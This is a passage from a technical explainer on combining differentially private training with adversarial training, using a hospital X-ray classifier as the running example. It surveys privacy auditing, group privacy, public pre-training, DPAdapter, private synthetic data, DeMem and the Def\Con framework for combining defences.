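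Researchers are still studying the gap between proven and audited privacy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that there is good reason to hope that the proven ε greatly overstates the true ε, and proposes using the audited ε as a goal when designing algorithms. Designers who do this risk producing algorithms that are hard to audit rather than private, much as gradient masking can make a fragile model look robust.

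Nobody seems to have published an audit of adversarial training combined with DP-SGD. *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios* (2024) uses adversarial samples to audit models, but it does not audit this combination. Thakkar and colleagues report attack accuracy but no lower bound on ε, and their CIFAR-10 figures for DP-Adv are inconsistent. Before any allowance for chance, the reported share of members among the flagged records would suggest an ε of about 2.2, while the reported accuracy would suggest about 0.2.

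A single-run audit would be the most practical choice for DP-Adv because each run takes so long. The hospital would need to plant X-rays as well as gradients. A planted gradient enters after the program has made the adversarial examples, so it can't reveal whether one patient's image influences how the program alters another's. A planted X-ray goes through the whole procedure and could reveal such a fault if the auditor designed it to. She would still have to inspect the code for sampling errors and undeclared use of the data.

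### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a correct proof with a small ε doesn't prevent an attacker from learning facts about the population, because differential privacy only compares training with a record to training without it. If the employer submits the applicant's X-ray and the network labels it "pneumonia", he learns something about her health. He would learn almost the same if she had never been a patient at the hospital, because the network learned to recognize pneumonia from thousands of other people. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a useful model must contain some information from its training data, so no method can rule out every inference.

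**Correlated records** are a more serious problem. Suppose the hospital screened a household of five during a tuberculosis outbreak, so its dataset contains either all five X-rays or none. An attacker who detects the household's presence learns that all five were patients. By group privacy, an ε of 1 for one record becomes 5 for the household, and the limit on the attack's accuracy rises from 73.1% to 99.3%. The guarantee for a single record is still correct, but the family would want to know the limit for all five together.

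The hospital can handle one common form of this problem by treating all of a patient's X-rays as one record. It then has to sample by patient, clip each patient's total contribution to a training step, and track privacy loss by patient. This doesn't help with relatives or other patients whose records reveal something about that patient, unless the hospital also protects them as a group.

**Public pre-training data** gets no protection from the guarantee. In Bu and Zhang's best models, for example, ε doesn't cover the ImageNet photographs. If the hospital starts from a network trained on a public X-ray collection that includes the applicant's scan, private fine-tuning doesn't remove what the network has already memorised about the scan. Someone may also have put a file online without the patient's consent. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2022 study of language models by Brown and colleagues,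 which found that the line between public and private data is blurred and that people's expectations depend on the context in which they shared something.

Ponomareva and colleagues also stress that differential privacy deals only with anonymisation. A hospital can train a model with ε = 1 and still use X-rays without permission, keep them longer than necessary, or give too many staff access to the originals.

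## What lowers the cost, and what are the alternatives?

Public pre-training is the best-supported way to reduce the performance loss from combining adversarial training with DP-SGD. Adversarial training on synthetic images from a private generator looks promising in theory, but nobody seems to have reported how robust the resulting classifier is. Defences without a formal privacy guarantee often reduce accuracy less, but they can leave the most vulnerable records exposed.

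### Public pre-training

The hospital first trains a network on public images, without clipping or noise, and then uses DP-SGD to adapt the network to its own X-rays. The network has less left to learn in the private stage, which can be limited to the last layer. According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), the public images can be unlabelled or come from a different distribution. Bu and Zhang pretrained their CIFAR-10 model on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and private training reduced its clean accuracy less than that of any other model in the joint experiments.

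Pre-training preserves clean accuracy more reliably than robustness. Bu and Zhang also privately fine-tuned all layers of a vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise smiling faces. At ε = 2 its clean accuracy was 92.3%, only 0.6 points lower than without privacy. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, accuracy was 1.4% with privacy and 0.1% without it. Pre-training did not substitute for adversarial training, which neither version had.

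Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, raise three objections to this approach:

- Images scraped from the web may be sensitive even though anyone can download them. Calling a model "private" when it learned from such images could cause harm and erode public trust in differential privacy.
- The usual benchmarks may be a poor guide to sensitive domains, which public web data may not represent well. Pre-training on ImageNet may help much less with X-rays than with CIFAR-10.
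- Pre-training has helped the largest models most, and these are too large for users to run on their own devices. A clinic might have to send its patients' X-rays to an outside company to get a diagnosis, which could be a net loss for privacy.

The ε for the hospital's own X-rays remains valid despite these objections. The hospital could address the first two by pre-training on X-rays from patients who had agreed to that use, if it could find enough of them.

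### Larger batches and larger models

In a larger batch, the noise is divided among more records. But each record also takes part more often, so the hospital needs a higher noise multiplier σ for the same guarantee. The Rényi formula that gave the 56.4% limit on attack accuracy shows how these effects balance. Holding R fixed and solving for the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient gives

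$$\frac{\sigma C}{b} = \frac{C}{Nq\sqrt{\ln\left(1+(e^{R/T}-1)/q^2\right)}}$$

As the batch grows to include the whole dataset, this falls to a minimum of $C\sqrt{T/R}/N$. The table applies the formula to the hospital's 10,000 X-rays, with 1,000 training steps and the same 56.4% limit.

| Batch size | σ | Noise per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.0297C |
| 100 | 1.42 | 0.0142C |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.0125C |
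| 10,000 | 125 | 0.0125C |

Increasing the batch size from 20 to 100 X-rays halves the noise. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 reduces the noise by only 12%, and DP-Adv must attack ten times as many images at every step. Larger batches also reduce the random differences between batches, which the formula doesn't include.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, reports that adversarial training needs a high-capacity network, while private training can use a small one without losing much accuracy. However, Bu and Zhang note that larger models tend to be more accurate at a fixed privacy budget, but leave open whether robustness also improves with size.

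Model size did not determine accuracy in the paper's own test on faces. At ε = 2, the vision transformer, with 6 million weights, was 12 points more accurate on clean images than the ResNet-18, which had 11 million.

### Pre-training for tolerance to noise

DP-SGD adds noise to the weights at every step, so a network that tolerates such noise should lose less accuracy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DPAdapter*, prepare a network for this during public pre-training. They build on sharpness-aware minimisation, which resembles adversarial training but alters the weights instead of the images:

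$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\Delta\|_2 \le r} L(\theta+\Delta)$$

At each step, the program estimates the change Δ to the weights that would raise the loss most, computes the gradient at the altered weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The standard method uses one small batch for both calculations. Wang and colleagues argue that a small batch gives a poor estimate of Δ, so DPAdapter uses a large batch to find Δ and a small one to compute the gradient.

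DPAdapter was tested on networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and privately fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. At ε = 4, it raised average accuracy from 72.92% to 77.09%. In a separate test, networks were pre-trained on 90% of CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of weight perturbation, then privately fine-tuned on the other 10%. As the perturbation increased, both tolerance to noise and accuracy after private training first rose and then fell. This supports the explanation that DPAdapter works by making networks more tolerant to noise.

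However, "robust accuracy" in the paper means accuracy after random noise has changed the weights, so it doesn't measure resistance to evasion attacks. Hayes, Balle and Kumar argue that adversarial training makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights, so DPAdapter might suit DP-Adv particularly well, but this is only a hypothesis. The method also needs public data related to the private data, so the objections to public pre-training apply to it too.

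Wang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that an adversarially trained network keeps some of its robustness when fine-tuned for another task. If this also holds under DP-SGD, the hospital could run most of its attacks on public images and use fewer attack steps in the private stage.

### Adversarial training on private synthetic data

The hospital could use DP-SGD to train an image generator instead of a classifier. It would then generate labelled synthetic X-rays and train an ordinary classifier only on those. Everything after training the generator is post-processing, so the classifier has the same ε as the generator. *Private Post-GAN Boosting* (2020) uses the same property to improve private synthetic data by rejection sampling without further privacy loss.

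This would remove several difficulties of DP-Adv. The hospital could run a hundred PGD steps per image, use batch normalisation or a universal perturbation, and try hundreds of settings without using more of its privacy budget. It could also publish the adversarial examples. A classifier that memorised its training images would only memorise synthetic ones. The hospital would still have to account for the privacy loss from tuning the generator and from any use of the real X-rays to choose the best classifier. *DPImageBench* (2025), which rates private image generators by the accuracy of classifiers trained on their output, also tests the effect of selecting the classifier with synthetic images.

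The main drawback is image quality. According to *Private Post-GAN Boosting*, noisy gradients often prevent a private generator from converging. Adversarial training can then make the classifier robust around images that don't look much like real X-rays, which wouldn't necessarily help it on real ones.

Synthetic images have given encouraging results in adversarial training without privacy. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) added images from a diffusion model to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reached 60.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for an earlier method that used extra real photographs. But the generator had no privacy protection, and the classifier also trained on the real CIFAR-10 images.

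No one seems to have published the robust accuracy of a classifier adversarially trained on private synthetic images. The closest evidence is in *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs* (2023), which scores synthetic datasets on several qualities. At ε = 1, data from DP-GAN, a private generator, scored 0.52 for robustness and 0.24 for usefulness, while real data scored 0.38 and 0.56. These are index values rather than accuracies, so they don't show how well the hospital's classifier would perform against PGD.

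Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, expect private synthetic data to combine well with later defences. They couldn't test this, because the method they tried was designed for tabular data and didn't work on their images.

### Defences without a guarantee

**Early stopping** limits robust overfitting with little or no loss of robust accuracy. In Thakkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, stopping halfway through training would have avoided the extra leakage from adversarial training, but not the leakage also found in the undefended network.

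**More training data** should help with both problems. Duddu and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that larger training sets reduce overfitting in adversarial training and make membership inference harder. But the hospital would have to find more patients, and each of them would also be at some risk.

**Distillation** trains a student network on labels from a teacher network. The student never sees the private X-rays, but the teacher's labels can still carry information about them. Aerni and colleagues broke multiple defences, including one that trained its final network only on synthetic images.

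A version called PATE does provide differential privacy. As Duddu and colleagues describe it, many teacher models train on separate parts of the private data, then label public images by a noisy vote. The hospital could adversarially train the student on those images without further privacy loss. But it would need public X-rays, and if it used 100 teachers, each would have only 100 private X-rays to learn from.

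**DeMem**, from Luo and Li, aims to reduce memorisation in adversarially trained models. It adds a penalty λΨ to the training loss, where Ψ is the variance of the losses within a batch. The table shows results for ordinary adversarial training before the slash and for adversarial training with DeMem after it.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
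|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 81.3% / 80.1% | 36.0% / 35.0% | 20.3% / 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8% / 80.8% | 44.4% / 42.9% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 50.9% / 50.5% | 15.8% / 15.6% | 67.2% / 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.4% / 49.3% | 18.9% / 16.8% | 52.6% / 47.8% |

DeMem lowers accuracy by at most about two points, but a lot of leakage remains. If the results in the first row held for X-rays, the employer with 10,000 members on his list would identify about 1,240 of them instead of 2,030. DeMem hardly helps on CIFAR-100. These figures are averages over the whole dataset, so the most vulnerable records could be much easier to identify.

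The explanation for DeMem is doubtful too. Luo and Li say that the penalty stops the network from memorising records with high losses, which tend to be the ones most at risk. But differentiating their formula shows that record i contributes to the gradient with the weight

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[1+2\lambda\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\right]$$

where N is the batch size here, $\ell_i$ is the record's loss and $\bar\ell$ is the batch average. Records with above-average losses therefore count more, and the network has a stronger incentive to fit them. The penalty may instead work by keeping the network from pushing already low losses even lower.

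Luo and Li also conclude that combining DP-SGD directly with adversarial training isn't viable. In their test, the combination reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%. For CIFAR-100, they report a clean accuracy of 20.35% in the abstract but 31.27% in the results table.

Luo and Li's settings make this a poor test of the combination. They used a noise multiplier of 0.05, so one record's clipped gradient can be 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. That provides practically no formal protection, yet the accuracy loss was very large. Thakkar and colleagues reached 43.1% clean accuracy with a small four-layer network at ε = 3, which suggests that Luo and Li tuned their private training badly.

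### Do the two defences conflict?

In their 2023 survey, Duddu and colleagues try to predict side effects from factors that influence overfitting and memorisation. They record how each factor relates to each defence and each risk. The table gives their entries for adversarial training and differential privacy.

| Factor | Adversarial training | Differential privacy | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
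| Smoothness of the loss | Higher | Lower | Low smoothness helps evasion |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Larger | Smaller | A short distance helps both attacks |
| Difference in outputs between members and non-members | Larger | Smaller | A large difference helps membership inference |
| Network capacity | Works better when high | Works better when low | High capacity helps membership inference |
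| Reliance on stable features | Higher | Higher | Low reliance helps membership inference |

The two defences have opposite effects on the first four factors, which fits the experiments in which each defence weakened protection against the attack it wasn't designed to stop. The entries for boundary distance and stable features imply that adversarial training makes membership inference harder, while the other two relevant entries imply that it becomes easier. Because the table gives the direction of each effect but not its size, nobody could have predicted the overall effect from it.

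Duddu, Zhang and Asokan ask a narrower question in their 2024 paper: can a developer combine two existing defences without modifying them? Their method, Def\Con, works as follows:

1. If both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when the second one changes the whole model or dataset, since this would overwrite the first.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the first one makes use of a weakness. Some watermarks, for example, are deliberate backdoors that let the owner recognise a stolen model. If the first defence doesn't use a weakness, there is no conflict.
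3. If it does, there is a conflict when the second defence removes that weakness.

Def\Con was correct for seven of eight combinations from earlier research and for 27 of the 30 that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested themselves on pictures of clothes and faces. Tuning resolved one of the three errors in their tests.

Adversarial training and DP-SGD both act during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan left this pair untested, along with nine other same-stage combinations. The reasoning in step 1 also assumes that one defence follows the other, whereas DP-Adv applies both in every update, so neither can overwrite the other. They accept that modifying the defences can make a same-stage pair work. The prediction is a good reason not to fine-tune an adversarially trained model with DP-SGD without retesting it, but it isn't evidence against DP-Adv.

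Def\Con wrongly predicted no conflict between adversarial training and later pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. In the test, pruning reduced robust accuracy from 77% to 46% on clothes and from 37% to 0% on faces. A hospital that prunes its network needs to measure robustness again afterwards.

The paper claims that modifying the training data before DP-SGD uses no privacy budget, which is too optimistic. Hu and colleagues showed that this can be false if one record affects what happens to another, as in deduplication.

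*Amulet* (2025), a software library for studying such interactions, lets researchers test side effects directly, but according to the paper, a comprehensive evaluation of the underlying factors is still missing.

### Language models and federated training

Researchers have privately fine-tuned the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with only modest losses in performance, according to *Advancing Differential Privacy*. Adding adversarial training would not require a new privacy proof, as long as the program still attacks each record separately. The attack could replace words in a patient's report instead of changing pixels. But words have no direct equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, and a small edit such as deleting "no" can reverse a diagnosis.

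In federated training, several hospitals train one network without pooling their X-rays. Each sends a central server an update computed from its own data. To protect a hospital's whole dataset, the server can clip each update and add noise to the sum. If each hospital makes its adversarial examples from only its own X-rays and the shared weights, the proof for DP-Adv still holds, with hospitals in place of records. A hospital could even use a universal perturbation for all its images, since clipping limits its entire contribution. Protection is harder with few participants, because with 20 hospitals the noise has to hide one contribution among 20 rather than among thousands.

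Evidence is lacking on how well adversarial training and differentially private training work together in language models or federated learning. Bu and Zhang leave language models to future work, and Duddu, Zhang and Asokan leave defences specific to language models and federated learning to later extensions of their framework. It is unclear whether any work from 2025 or 2026 has measured the accuracy and robustness of a language model or federated model trained with both defences.
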